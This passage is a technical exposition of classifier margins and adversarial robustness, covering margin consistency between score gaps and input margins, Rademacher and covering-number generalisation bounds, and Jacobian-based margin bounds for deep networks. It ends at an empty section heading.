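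Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, obtained both lower and upper bounds on the margin for the same images. A canary is a training image that they deliberately mislabelled. After training, they searched for a small perturbation that would restore the original label. The size of any such perturbation is an upper bound on the canary's margin, while the certified radius is a lower bound. In a network trained with interval bounds, the certified ℓ∞ radius averaged 0.009 for canaries and 0.046 for ordinary images. Perturbations of up to 8/255, or about 0.031, restored the original label for 32% of the canaries whose wrong label the network had learned. None of these perturbations lay inside a certified radius.

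The bounds were therefore consistent, as they must be if the proofs and the software are correct, but they were far apart for many images. The attack failed at 0.031 for about two thirds of the learned canaries, while the average certificate for the canaries was less than a third of 0.031. When the attack failed on an image, its true margin could lie anywhere from its certificate to beyond 0.031.

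A few nonlinear classifiers have margins that we can calculate exactly. A nearest-prototype classifier stores example points and gives each input the label of the closest one. As *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) explains, the distance to its boundary has a closed form. With one prototype per label, let p be the closest prototype and q a rival. The boundary between them is the set of points equally far from both, and its distance from x is

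(‖x − q‖² − ‖x − p‖²)/(2‖p − q‖)

If p = (0, 0), q = (4, 0) and x = (1, 1), the formula gives (10 − 2)/8 = 1, which is the distance from x to the boundary x₁ = 2. The squared distances are nonlinear in x, but ‖x‖² cancels when we subtract them, so the gap is linear and the linearised margin is exact. If a network computes features first, the formula gives the distance to the boundary in feature space. Dividing that distance by a Lipschitz constant for the earlier layers gives a certified lower bound on the input margin.

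Classifiers with known margins are also useful for testing verifiers. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) builds classifiers whose scores are polynomials, finds a point on the boundary, and places a ball of allowed perturbations so that it stops just short of that point. A separate check confirms that no other part of the boundary enters the ball. The classifier is therefore robust within the ball, but only by a small amount. If a verifier cannot prove this, it is too loose.

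Most studies of large networks report only the upper bound. In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) used DeepFool to track margins during training on three image datasets. When the attack failed to find a small perturbation, they added random noise to the image and tried again until it succeeded. The average measured margin peaked after the first pass through the training data, then fell while the test error was still improving. Misclassified images were closer to the boundary on average than correctly classified ones. Because the measurements are upper bounds, part of the fall could in principle come from DeepFool finding shorter perturbations late in training rather than from a change in the true margins.

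### Can the score gap rank inputs by margin?

Running a strong attack on every input takes a lot of computation, while the score gap is available as soon as the network makes a prediction. If the gap reliably ranks inputs by robustness, it can flag the fragile ones with no extra computation.

Ngnawé and colleagues call a classifier margin-consistent if the input margin and the score gap rank inputs in the same order. They prove that a classifier is margin-consistent if and only if, for every radius ε, some threshold λ on the gap separates the fragile inputs, those with margins of at most ε, from the others.

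To prove this, first suppose the two orders agree, and let λ be the score gap of the input with the largest margin that is at most ε. Every input with a gap of at most λ then has a margin of at most ε, so the threshold is correct. Now suppose the orders disagree. For example, one input has a margin of 2 and a gap of 3, while another has a margin of 1 and a gap of 5. At ε = 1.5 only the second input is fragile, but any threshold high enough to include it also includes the first.

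The published proof does not handle ties. Two inputs with equal margins but different gaps violate the definition, yet a threshold can still classify both correctly at every ε. This matters only if the definition covers a finite set of inputs. If it covers the whole input space and the scores are continuous, moving the input with the larger gap slightly towards the boundary gives it the smaller margin but still the larger gap, so margin and gap rank the two inputs in opposite orders.

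Ngnawé and colleagues measured ℓ∞ margins for 10,000 small colour test photographs to see how close real networks come to margin consistency. They used the FAB attack, which repeatedly linearises the boundary, as DeepFool does, but also pulls each step back towards the original image. They did not limit the perturbation size, so that every image would get a measured margin.

As a check, they calculated the share of images that each network classified correctly and that had a measured margin above 8/255, and compared it with the network's accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, at the same radius. The two differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points for networks with 10 classes and 0.5 for those with 100. The agreement is good, but both figures come from attacks, which could miss the same perturbations.

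In the 30 networks (of 32) with Kendall correlations of at least 0.68, a randomly chosen fragile image (margin at most 8/255) had a smaller gap than a randomly chosen robust one (margin above 8/255) 93% to 98% of the time. A gap threshold set to catch 95% of the fragile images also flagged 12% to 33% of the robust ones. In the two exceptions noted earlier, such a threshold flagged about 83% of the robust images, which makes it almost useless.

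The gap can also reduce the computation needed to test a whole network. Ngnawé and colleagues attacked 500 randomly chosen images, found the gap threshold that best matched the results, and applied it to all 10,000. This gave good estimates of accuracy under attack for the strongly consistent networks, but not for the two exceptions.

### Why the ranking works in some networks and fails in others

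With two labels, the score gap equals the input margin multiplied by the average rate at which the gap falls along the shortest path to the boundary. The gap therefore ranks inputs by input margin well if this rate is similar for all of them.

A Lipschitz constant is not enough to ensure this, because it sets a maximum rate of change but no minimum. In the earlier example, the gap rises steeply to 10 and then falls slowly. It never changes by more than 10 per unit of distance, yet the point with the larger gap has the smaller margin.

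If the rate has a positive minimum ℓ as well as a maximum L, the gap correctly ranks any two inputs whose margins differ by more than a factor of L/ℓ. In the example the rates are 10 and 1.1, so the order is guaranteed only when the margins differ by more than a factor of about nine.

Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that the rate is similar across inputs when the layers before the last one act as a local isometry, meaning they multiply all nearby distances by the same constant. This only has to hold in directions that lead straight to the boundary. The nearest boundary point in input space would then correspond to the nearest one in feature space, and the two distances would be proportional. The distance in feature space is also proportional to the score gap if the last layer's weight vectors are equally far apart, as described earlier.

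The measurements are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. The input margin was correlated with the distance between an image's features and those of its nearest adversarial example, and that distance was correlated with the score gap. An isometry would produce both correlations, but a looser relationship could also produce them.

The mismatch in the two exceptions must arise mostly in the earlier layers, rather than from the unequal spacing of the last layer's weights. Replacing the score gap with the exact distance to the boundary in feature space, which accounts for that spacing, raised their correlations only from 0.28 to 0.32 and from 0.43 to 0.45.

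Those layers still contain information about the margin. For each of the two exceptions, Ngnawé and colleagues measured the margins of 5,000 training images and trained a small network to predict those margins from the features, holding out 1,000 of the images for validation. They call the prediction a pseudo-margin, and it ranked the test images better than the score gap did.

| Network | Score used for ranking | Kendall correlation with measured margin | Robust images flagged when catching 95% of fragile ones |
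|---|---|---|---|
| First exception | Score gap | 0.28 | 83% |
| | Pseudo-margin | 0.57 | 51% |
| Second exception | Score gap | 0.43 | 83% |
| | Pseudo-margin | 0.62 | 33% |

Both correlations are still lower than those of the other 30 networks, and training the predictor requires thousands of attacks.

Neither the score gap nor the pseudo-margin is a certificate, and an attacker who knows about the check may be able to get around it. FAB's adversarial examples had very small gaps, so a threshold would flag them. But FAB stops at the nearest boundary point, and an attacker with a larger budget could continue past it until the gap for the wrong label was large. Ngnawé and colleagues leave such inputs to future work.

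Very long training might also weaken the ranking. When training continues after the training error reaches zero, the features of each class tend to gather around a single point, an effect called neural collapse. If the features within a class became identical, every image in that class would have the same score gap, whatever its margin.

### Follow-up studies

Later work has applied margin consistency more often than it has tested it. In *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity*, Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to 143 microscope slides of lung tumours, giving more weight during training to slides with small score gaps. They report Kendall correlations of 0.88 in training and 0.64 in validation, which they describe as measuring the alignment between features and scores, not between scores and margins found by attacks.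 Since the last layer is linear, the formula for linear classifiers already ties the score gap to the distance in feature space. The correlations therefore provide little evidence on the harder question of whether that distance reflects the input margin.

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) provides more relevant evidence from 84 runs with convolutional networks and transformers. In the convolutional networks, how far the scores moved under perturbation was almost unrelated to the score gap (rank correlation −0.02). Images with small gaps were therefore most likely to change label, because a smaller shift in the scores could close the gap. The same mechanism would make a network margin-consistent. But the study counted label changes under given perturbations and did not measure the distance to the boundary, so the link between small gaps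 and label changes could be weaker for worst-case noise.

Adding the gradient to the gap might seem an obvious improvement. Jung and Szyller chose their canaries with the score

(score gap) − ε‖gradient of the gap‖₁

which is the linear prediction of the smallest gap that ℓ∞ noise of size ε can produce. This shows which images should change label at ε, but it does not rank them by linearised margin. At ε = 0.1, an image with a gap of 1 and a gradient norm of 20 scores −1, while one with a gap of 10 and a gradient norm of 120 scores −2. The second looks more fragile, yet its linearised margin is 0.083 and that of the first is only 0.05.

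In one of their comparisons, the average perturbation needed to restore a canary's original label was 5.1/255 for images chosen with this score, 4.5/255 for images chosen by the smallest gap and 4.0/255 for images chosen at random. The images chosen with the linear prediction therefore did not end up closer to the boundary. But the comparison is not a fair test of the ranking, because the network had been retrained with the wrong labels, and the averages include only canaries whose wrong label it had learned. It had learned the wrong label for 98% of the canaries chosen with the linear prediction but only 23% of the others.

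## Why does a large margin limit a linear classifier's generalisation error?

A linear classifier can label its training points correctly and still do badly on new ones, because training chooses the weights to fit those particular points. With enough input coordinates, some choice of weights will fit any set of labels, even random ones. But a classifier that fits random labels will have only a small margin.

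Suppose n training inputs xᵢ each have length at most 1 and a label yᵢ of +1 or −1, and the weight vector w has length 1. If w classifies every point correctly with a margin of at least γ, the average of yᵢ(w·xᵢ) is at least γ. That average is the dot product of w and the vector (y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ)/n, so it cannot exceed that vector's length. When the labels are random, the terms mostly cancel, and the length is typically no more than about 1/√n. A classifier can therefore fit 60,000 random labels only with a margin of about 0.004 or less, so a margin of 0.1 on 60,000 real labels is strong evidence of a pattern that will also hold for new points.

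The limit of 1/√n is attainable. If each of the n inputs has a 1 in its own coordinate and 0 elsewhere, the weights yᵢ/√n fit any labels with a margin of exactly 1/√n, so a classifier can reach this margin by only memorising the labels.

### Margin loss is adversarial error

For a classifier f(x) = w·x with ‖w‖₂ = 1, the signed ℓ2 margin is y(w·x). (An extra coordinate that equals 1 for every input can replace the constant b.) As noted earlier, the margin loss at γ equals the adversarial error at γ, both on the training set and on the population.

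This identity joins the study of robustness to the study of generalisation. Margin bounds have the form

test error ≤ (training margin loss at γ) + (complexity term)

where the test error is the error on the whole population. By the identity, a classifier's error on new, unperturbed points is at most its adversarial error on the training points plus a complexity term. The bound holds even if nobody ever attacks the classifier.

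### Deriving the bound

If the training points are independent draws from the population and γ is fixed in advance, the bound follows in five steps.

1. **Replace the error with a ramp.** The ramp loss is 1 when the signed margin is zero or negative, falls in a straight line to 0 at γ, and stays at 0 beyond that. It is never below the ordinary error or above the margin loss at γ. We therefore only need to compare its population average with its training average.
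2. **Introduce random signs.** Let G be the largest amount by which the population average exceeds the training average for any w of length 1. Imagine a second sample of n points that stands in for the population. Swapping matching points between the two samples at random doesn't change the average value of G, and this leads to a limit of twice the Rademacher complexity of the ramp losses. The Rademacher complexity of a set of functions is the average, over random signs σᵢ, of the largest value of (σ₁h(x₁) + … + σₙh(xₙ))/n for any function h in the set. It measures how well the functions can match coin tosses.
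3. **Remove the ramp.** The ramp's slope is never steeper than 1/γ. By a result called the contraction inequality, the complexity of the ramp losses is at most 1/γ times the complexity of the scores w·x.
4. **Calculate the complexity of the scores.** The w that best matches the signs points along σ₁x₁ + … + σₙxₙ, so the complexity is the average length of this sum divided by n. The cross terms in the squared length average to zero, which leaves at most n. The complexity is therefore at most √n/n = 1/√n.
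5. **Allow for an unlucky sample.** Replacing one training point changes G by at most 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how far such a quantity strays from its average, adds √(ln(1/δ)/2n) for a probability of failure of at most δ.

Together, these steps show that with probability at least 1 − δ, every w of length 1 satisfies

test error ≤ (training margin loss at γ) + 2/(γ√n) + √(ln(1/δ)/2n)

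Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, proved a similar bound with 4 in place of 2. Their definition of complexity includes an absolute value, which introduces an extra factor of two in the contraction step.

For n = 60,000, the complexity term 2/(γ√n) is 0.08 at γ = 0.1 and 0.82 at γ = 0.01. The last term is 0.005 for δ = 0.05. If noise of size 0.1 makes the classifier wrong on 3% of the training points, its test error is at most about 12%. If we try 100 values of γ and keep the best result, we must replace δ with δ/100, which raises the last term to 0.008.

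With smaller data sets or smaller margins, the bound is often useless. Fawzi and colleagues' linear classifier of handwritten 4s and 5s, described earlier, had an average margin of about 0.08 on 2,000 training images of length 1. The complexity term is 0.56 at γ = 0.08, and a smaller γ makes it larger. A larger γ doesn't lower the bound either, because at most a fraction 0.08/γ of the images can have margins above γ, and the others count towards the margin loss. The bound is therefore at least 0.56 for every γ, although the classifier got only 7% of the test images wrong.

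The bound also gets worse with more labels. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) gives a version for K labels. Its complexity term is 4K/(γ√n) when each label's weight vector has length at most 1, where γ is the score gap. For ten labels, 60,000 points and γ = 0.1, this term is 1.63, so the bound is above the largest possible error rate of 1 and guarantees nothing.

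### A margin in place of a dimension

The bound does not depend on the number of input coordinates, d, so it holds even when d is infinite, as it is for some support vector machines with curved boundaries. Bounds that ignore margins depend on d. For example, the general bound in *A Fine-Grained Understanding of Uniform Convergence for Halfspaces* (2026) is proportional to (d·ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ))/n for a linear classifier that makes no training errors.

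A bound based on the margin γ replaces the number of dimensions d with 1/γ², so a margin of 0.1 corresponds to 100 dimensions, however many coordinates the inputs have. When some linear classifier separates the n training points with margin γ, the best possible guarantee for any learning algorithm is of order min(d, 1/γ²)/n, according to *Stable Sample Compression Schemes* (2020). The margin therefore gives a better guarantee than the number of dimensions only if γ is larger than about 1/√d, which is 0.036 for a 784-pixel image.

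### Why the margin must be relative to the size of the data

Multiplying every input by 10 multiplies every margin by 10, but the classifier makes the same predictions. The margin alone therefore cannot determine how well a classifier generalises. If the inputs have length at most R, step 4 gives R/√n instead of 1/√n, and the complexity term becomes 2R/(γ√n). This depends on the ratio γ/R, which rescaling leaves unchanged.

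For example, an image with 784 pixel values between 0 and 1 can have a length of up to 28. With R = 28, a margin of 0.1 is a relative margin of only 0.0036, and with 60,000 images the complexity term is 2.3. Step 4 uses only the average squared length, so R can be the root-mean-square length instead of the maximum. A few unusually long inputs then have little effect on R.

### Sharper bounds

The derivation above gives the same complexity term whether the margin loss is 0 or 50%, but low error rates can be estimated more precisely than rates near 50%. If a fixed classifier is wrong on a fraction p of the population, its error rate on n random points has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). With n = 60,000, this is 0.2 percentage points when p is 50% and 0.04 when p is 1%. When few training points have small margins, the complexity term should therefore shrink faster than 1/√n as n grows.

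Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor proved the first margin bounds of this kind in 1999, with one bound for training sets where every margin is at least γ and a weaker one for other training sets. Bartlett and Mendelson removed a logarithmic factor from the weaker bound. In 2003 McAllester combined the two cases in one formula, but with an extra term that usually dominates when every margin is large. *Near-Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Support Vector Machines* (Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen, 2020) removed that term. *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces* (Larsen and Schalburg, 2025) then gave the best possible formula, up to a constant factor.

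The table shows how much each bound adds to the training margin loss L, omitting constant factors and terms in δ. The last two columns use n = 60,000 and γ = 0.1.

| Bound | Amount added to L | L = 0 | L = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor | ln²(n)/(γ²n) if L = 0, otherwise ln(n)/(γ√n) | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Bartlett and Mendelson | 1/(γ√n) | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| McAllester | √(L·ln(n)/(γ²n)) + ln(n)/(γ²n) + √(ln(n)/n) | 0.032 | 0.075 |
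| Grønlund and colleagues | √(L·ln(n)/(γ²n)) + ln(n)/(γ²n) | 0.018 | 0.061 |
| Larsen and Schalburg | √(L·ln(e/L)/(γ²n)) + ln(eγ²n)/(γ²n) | 0.012 | 0.036 |

Because the constants are missing, these numbers show how the formulas compare but are not guarantees.

In full, the theorem of Larsen and Schalburg covers any population of inputs with length at most 1 and two labels. There is a constant c such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every w of length 1 and every γ between 1/√n and 1 satisfy

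test error ≤ L + c·[√(L·(ln(e/L)/(γ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n)) + ln(eγ²n)/(γ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n]

When L is zero, the square-root term disappears and the bound falls almost as fast as 1/n. When L is a fixed fraction such as 20%, the square-root term dominates and the bound is of order 1/(γ√n), as in the five-step derivation. The theorem covers all margins at once, so we can choose γ after seeing the data. For inputs of length up to R, we replace γ with γ/R.

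### Proving the tight bound with random projections

The proof replaces the infinitely many possible weight vectors with a finite list. For N fixed classifiers, the chance that any of them has a misleading training error is at most the sum of their separate chances, and allowing for this adds terms of order √(L·ln(N)/n) and ln(N)/n to the error bound. The number of points in a fine grid grows exponentially with the dimension d, so using a grid as the list would make ln(N) proportional to d. Large margins allow a much shorter list, because small changes to the scores don't change which side of the boundary a point with a large margin is on.

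Grønlund and colleagues construct the list as follows:

1. Multiply w and every input by the same random matrix with k rows, whose entries are independent and normally distributed with variance 1/k. This reduces d coordinates to k. The score w·x changes by less than γ/4, except with a probability that falls exponentially as γ²k grows.
2. Round each coordinate of the projected w at random to one of the two nearest multiples of 1/√k, so that its average stays the same. The scores again change by less than γ/4, with similarly rare exceptions. The number of possible weight vectors is now exponential in k instead of d.
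3. Compare the population and the training set at a margin of γ/2. A point that w misclassifies usually ends up with a margin below γ/2, and a training point with a margin above γ usually keeps one above γ/2. The rounded classifier's margin loss at γ/2 therefore connects the test error of w to its training margin loss at γ.

Choosing k is difficult because a larger k makes the list longer, while a smaller k produces more exceptions in steps 1 and 2. Grønlund and colleagues add the full probability of an exception to the bound, so they need a k of about ln(n)/γ² to make that probability negligible, which introduces the factor ln(n) in their result.

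Larsen and Schalburg use the fact that exceptions occur in both the population and the training set, so most of their effect cancels. After a preliminary step that gives every input length 1, the probability that projection and rounding move a point across γ/2 depends only on its original margin. This probability can replace the ramp loss in the contraction argument, and its slope is far smaller than 1/γ when γ²k is large. The part that doesn't cancel is therefore small enough when k is about ln(e/L)/γ². For γ = 0.1 and L = 0.1, that is about 330 dimensions, up to a constant factor, regardless of how many coordinates the original inputs have.

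### What the lower bounds rule out

The upper bound is tight because Grønlund and colleagues had already proved a matching lower bound. For almost any choice of γ, n and a target margin loss τ, they construct a population with the following property. With at least a constant probability, some w of length 1 has a training margin loss of at most τ, but its test error exceeds that margin loss by at least a constant times

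√(τ·ln(e/τ)/(γ²n)) + ln(γ²n)/(γ²n)

Therefore, a bound that depends only on the margin, the margin loss, n and δ, and holds for every population and every w, can be at most a constant factor tighter than Larsen and Schalburg's. But real data may be much easier than the constructed population, and training may not choose the bad w.

A second lower bound by Grønlund and colleagues applies to every learning algorithm. For each algorithm, there is a population on which some w has a small margin loss but, with probability at least 1/100, the algorithm's classifier has a test error of at least τ plus a constant times 1/(γ²n) + √(τ/(γ²n)). This bound has no logarithmic factors, so a good algorithm might avoid them in its error.

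*Stable Sample Compression Schemes* showed that support vector machines do avoid them when a boundary through the origin separates the classes. The perceptron, an older algorithm that adjusts its weights after each mistake, also avoids them in this case if it cycles through the data until it makes no mistakes. The perceptron doesn't maximise the margin, so this guarantee requires only that a boundary with a large margin exists.

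Hanneke and Kontorovich (2026), in *Sharp margin-based generalization bounds for realizable SVM*, give an explicit constant. If the longest training input has length R and the support vector machine separates the training points with margin γ, then with probability at least 1 − δ

test error ≤ 648·(R²/γ² + ln(1/δ))/n

The proof counts the sets of q held-out points for which a classifier trained on the remaining points gets all q wrong. If the classifier often failed on new points, there would be many such sets. Hanneke and Kontorovich prove that there are at most e^(8/γ² + 2q) of them when inputs have length at most 1 and margins are at least γ.

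The newer bound's better rate helps only with a great deal of data. For R = 1, γ = 0.1, n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, the newer bound is 1.11, compared with about 0.09 from the five-step derivation. If we ignore the terms in δ, the newer bound is smaller only when γ√n exceeds 324, which at γ = 0.1 requires more than 10 million training points, and by then both bounds are below 0.7%.

### Adversarial error on new data

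A classifier can be robust on its training points but not on new ones. Yin and colleagues cite an image network whose accuracy under attack was 96% on its training images but only 47% on test images. For linear classifiers, the same derivation gives an upper limit on this gap.

For Euclidean noise of size ε and weights of length 1, the adversarial test error is the population's margin loss at ε. To bound it, we shift the ramp to the right by ε, so that the loss is 1 up to a margin of ε and reaches 0 at ε + γ. Its steepest slope is still 1/γ, so the other steps don't change:

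adversarial test error at ε ≤ (training margin loss at ε + γ) + 2/(γ√n) + √(ln(1/δ)/2n)

The complexity term is the same as for ordinary error, but the training term grows because more points have margins of at most ε + γ than of at most γ. With ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, for example, we count the misclassified training points and those within 0.15 of the boundary.

*Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) allows any w with ‖w‖₂ ≤ W and finds that Euclidean noise adds up to εW/(2√n) to the Rademacher complexity. The term arises because the noise lowers each classifier's output margin by ε‖w‖₂, which depends on the length of w. If every w has length 1, the reduction is the same for all classifiers and the term disappears. Even when the length can vary, noise of size 0.1 raises the upper bound on the complexity by only 5% for inputs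 of length at most 1.

### ℓ∞ noise and the number of inputs

The worst ℓ∞ noise of size ε lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁. If w has Euclidean length 1, ‖w‖₁ can be anywhere from 1 to √d, so noise of the same size can lower one classifier's score by up to √d times as much as another's. This variation gives the classifiers another way to match random signs.

The robust score is y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁. In the Rademacher complexity, its second part contributes at most the average of the largest value of −ε‖w‖₁(σ₁ + … + σₙ)/n for any w. This is positive only when the signs have a negative sum, and it is then at most ε√d times the size of their average. The average sign has a typical size of at most 1/√n, and its sum is negative no more than half the time, so the contribution is at most ½ε√(d/n). The complexity term in the bound becomes

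(2/γ)·(1/√n + ½ε√(d/n))

and the training term becomes the fraction of points with y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁ ≤ γ.

Yin and colleagues found the same dependence on ε, d and n with a constant twice as large, and Awasthi and colleagues later obtained the factor of ½. Both prove that the robust complexity is at least a constant times ε√(d/n), so a better proof cannot remove the dependence on d. However, high complexity means only that some classifier in the set could generalise badly, and the trained one may still generalise well.

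For inputs of length 1 with 784 coordinates, ℓ∞ noise of size ε = 0.01 raises the complexity by 14%. At n = 60,000 and γ = 0.1, this increases the complexity term from 0.082 to 0.093. If the typical pixel brightness s stays fixed as the number of pixels d grows, the images' length grows as s√d, and the extra complexity is a fraction ε/(2s) of the ordinary complexity at every resolution. With s = 0.3 and ε = 0.1, this fraction is 17%.

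Yin and colleagues tested how dimension affects linear classifiers of handwritten digits, training each on 1,000 images. They resized the images to 196, 784 and 3,136 pixels and adjusted the brightness so that each image kept its Euclidean length. The gap between adversarial training and test error grew with the number of pixels, as the theory predicts. But each fourfold increase in pixels halved their brightness, so noise of a given size became twice as large relative to the image. The experiment therefore doesn't show that higher resolution hurts generalisation when brightness stays the same.

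Bounding a different norm of the weights removes the factor √d. Awasthi and colleagues prove that for ℓr noise and weights with a bounded ℓp norm, the extra term has no power of d if 1/r + 1/p is at least 1. ℓ2 noise with ℓ2-bounded weights just meets this condition. ℓ∞ noise requires a bound on the weights' ℓ1 norm, the dual of the ℓ∞ norm.

If ‖w‖₁ = 1, the worst ℓ∞ noise of size ε reduces every classifier's margin by exactly ε, and the margin loss for ℓ∞ margins equals the adversarial error for ℓ∞ noise. The shifted ramp then works as it does in the Euclidean case. For inputs whose coordinates are between −1 and 1, the complexity of the scores is at most √(2·ln(2d)/n), which depends on the dimension d only through a logarithm. With n = 60,000 and γ = 0.1, the complexity term is 0.31 for 784 coordinates and 0.41 for 150,528, the number in a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph.

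The data determine which norm gives the smaller bound. The ℓ1 bound does best when most coordinates are nonzero but only a few determine the label. The Euclidean bound does best when each input has few nonzero coordinates but all the weights matter.

In the digit experiments, adding an ℓ1 penalty during training reduced the adversarial generalisation gap, both for linear classifiers and for a four-layer network. Yin and colleagues plotted only the gap, which a penalty can also shrink by raising the training error. Their results support the theory's prediction about generalisation but don't show that the penalty made the classifiers more robust on new images.

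## Do Jacobian-based margin bounds explain generalisation in deep networks?

A large margin limits a linear classifier's generalisation error in any number of dimensions. Similar guarantees for deep networks use the Jacobian to bound the input margin from below, but for realistic images and networks they are far too weak to explain the low test error.

### Counting cells instead of classifiers

Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, start from the idea that a classifier should do about as well on a new point as on a similar training point. To define this property, which they call algorithmic robustness, they divide the set of all possible labelled points into K cells before training. A learning algorithm is (K, ε)-robust if the loss at any point differs by at most ε from the loss at any training point in the same cell.

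Large input margins make ε zero. If a classifier labels every training point correctly with an input margin above γ, we can divide the inputs into cells at most γ across and split each cell by label. Any new point in the same cell as a training point then has the same label and lies within that point's margin, so the classifier labels it correctly too.

The bound then follows in three steps:

1. The training error and the test error are both averages over cells. The first weights each cell by its share of the n training points, and the second by its probability.
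2. If ε is zero, the two averages can differ only because these weights differ. The generalisation error is therefore at most the sum of the absolute differences between the weights.
3. That sum is twice the largest difference for any group of cells. There are 2^K groups, and for each one the chance that its training share exceeds its probability by λ/2 or more is at most exp(−nλ²/2). The chance that the sum reaches λ is therefore at most 2^K·exp(−nλ²/2).

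Setting this chance equal to δ gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

generalisation error ≤ ε + √((2K·ln 2 + 2·ln(1/δ))/n)

for losses between 0 and 1. The number of weights in the network does not appear. If some training points have margins of at most γ, the same argument works after we add their fraction to the bound.

We usually learn the margin only after training, so we cannot fix the number of cells, K, in advance. Xu and Mannor therefore replace δ with δ/(K(K + 1)), which makes the bound hold for every K at once. With 4,000 cells, 60,000 training points and δ = 0.05, this raises the bound only from 0.304 to 0.305.

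### The dimension in the exponent

Sokolić and colleagues apply this result to deep networks. They assume that the inputs lie on a k-dimensional surface, which (C_M/ρ)^k balls of radius ρ can cover. The constant C_M describes the size and shape of the surface. Balls of radius γ/2 are γ across, so with N labels there are at most N(2C_M/γ)^k cells. With m training points, the bound becomes

generalisation error ≤ √(2·ln 2·N·(2C_M/γ)^k/m) + √(2·ln(1/δ)/m)

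The first term is proportional to γ^(−k/2)/√m. The table shows its size for 10 labels and C_M/γ = 10.

| Dimension k | Cells | First term with 60,000 training points | Training points needed to bring it to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,000 | 0.30 | 5,500 |
| 3 | 80,000 | 1.36 | 111,000 |
| 5 | 3.2 × 10⁷ | 27 | 4.4 × 10⁷ |
| 20 | 1.0 × 10²⁷ | 1.6 × 10¹¹ | 1.5 × 10²⁷ |

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound in this example is already useless in three dimensions. Even handwritten digits can vary in more than three ways, including slant, thickness, width, height and position.

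The square root makes the bound looser than necessary. When all the training margins exceed γ, the classifier can be wrong only in cells that contain no training point. On average, these cells have a total probability of at most K/(e·m). This bound is 0.02 for k = 2, 0.49 for k = 3 and 9.8 for k = 4, so it stays below 1 for only one more dimension than the square-root bound.

No bound that uses only the training margins can avoid this growth. Suppose there are M equally likely inputs, all more than 2γ apart, and m training points drawn from them. A classifier could give the right label within γ of every training point and the wrong label everywhere else. Its training margins would all be at least γ, but its test error would be at least 1 − m/M, and in k dimensions M can grow like (1/γ)^k. A linear classifier has a single flat boundary, so it cannot fit each training point separately like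 this, and its bound depends on 1/γ in the same way whatever the dimension.

Sokolić and colleagues then replace γ with their lower bounds on the margin, which divide the score gap by a Jacobian norm or a product of weight norms. The resulting bound does not depend on the network's depth or width if the gap and the norm stay the same. But if the Jacobian norm doubles, the first term grows by a factor of 2^(k/2), or 1,024 for k = 20.

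### Counting only the occupied cells

Many of the cells may have almost no probability. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, replace most of the dependence on K with T, the number of cells that contain at least one training point. When ε is zero and the loss is at most 1, their bound on how far the test error exceeds the training error is

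(√2 + 1)√(T·ln(2K/δ)/n) + 2T·ln(2K/δ)/n

K now appears only inside a logarithm. If the cell probabilities fall exponentially from the most likely to the least, T grows only as a power of ln n. Earlier researchers proved that √K is unavoidable in the worst case, but this does not rule out a better bound for data that occupy few cells.

This removes the astronomical numbers, but the requirement on the data is still severe. For the 20-dimensional example with n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is below 1 only if the training points occupy at most 96 cells. Each cell would then hold more than 600 images on average, all with the same label and within γ of each other. To bring the bound down to 0.3, the points must occupy at most 11 cells, barely more than one per label.

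Kawaguchi and colleagues found that T was far smaller than K on real data. But the bound is useful only if T is also far smaller than n. In ordinary networks, adversarial perturbations are usually much smaller than the difference between two photographs, so cells narrower than the margin would mostly hold one image each.

### What happens to the Jacobian in deeper networks?

Sokolić and colleagues looked for evidence that the Jacobian explains generalisation even though the bounds are loose. Their networks had two to five layers, with hidden layers 784 to 4,704 units wide. They trained each design five times on 5,000 handwritten digits. The only regularisation was weight normalisation, which keeps every row of each weight matrix at length 1.

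All the networks reached 100% training accuracy except the smallest, which reached 99.6%. Test accuracy rose with depth and width, to about 96%, so the generalisation error fell as the networks grew.

Bounds based on Frobenius norms predict the opposite. Adding three layers of width 784 multiplies the product of these norms by 21,952, as in the earlier example, and the score gaps grew far too little to offset this. The spectral norms were much smaller but all exceeded 1, so their product also grew with depth.

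On the training images, the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian fell as the networks got deeper and wider, and was never above about 2.5. On the test images, it rose with depth, and slightly with width, within a range of about 2 to 10.

Sokolić and colleagues argue that the Jacobian norm on the training images is the relevant one, because their tightest margin bound depends on the Jacobian only in a ball around each training point. They approximate the largest norm in the ball by the norm at the training point itself, and conclude that the fall in this norm is a reasonable explanation for why larger networks generalise better. They accept that their bound over all possible inputs is loose because the norm rises on test images.

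The test images are also a problem for the first bound. The covering argument guarantees a test image's label only if the image shares a cell with a training image, which places it inside that training image's ball. If the test images with large Jacobians share cells with training images, the largest norm in the balls must rise with depth, and the bound gets worse. Otherwise, the argument does not guarantee their labels. The measurements are maxima, so they may reflect only a few unusual images. Averages, or norms measured throughout the balls, would be better evidence.

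Softmax saturation could also explain both trends, because the measured Jacobian includes the final softmax. In the deeper networks, even the least confident training image had a softmax output close to 1 for the correct label, so the Jacobian would be small on the training images even if the boundary were no further away. Some test images lie closer to a boundary, where the softmax is steep. The falling norm on training images is therefore weak evidence that their margins grew.

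### Multiplying over layers

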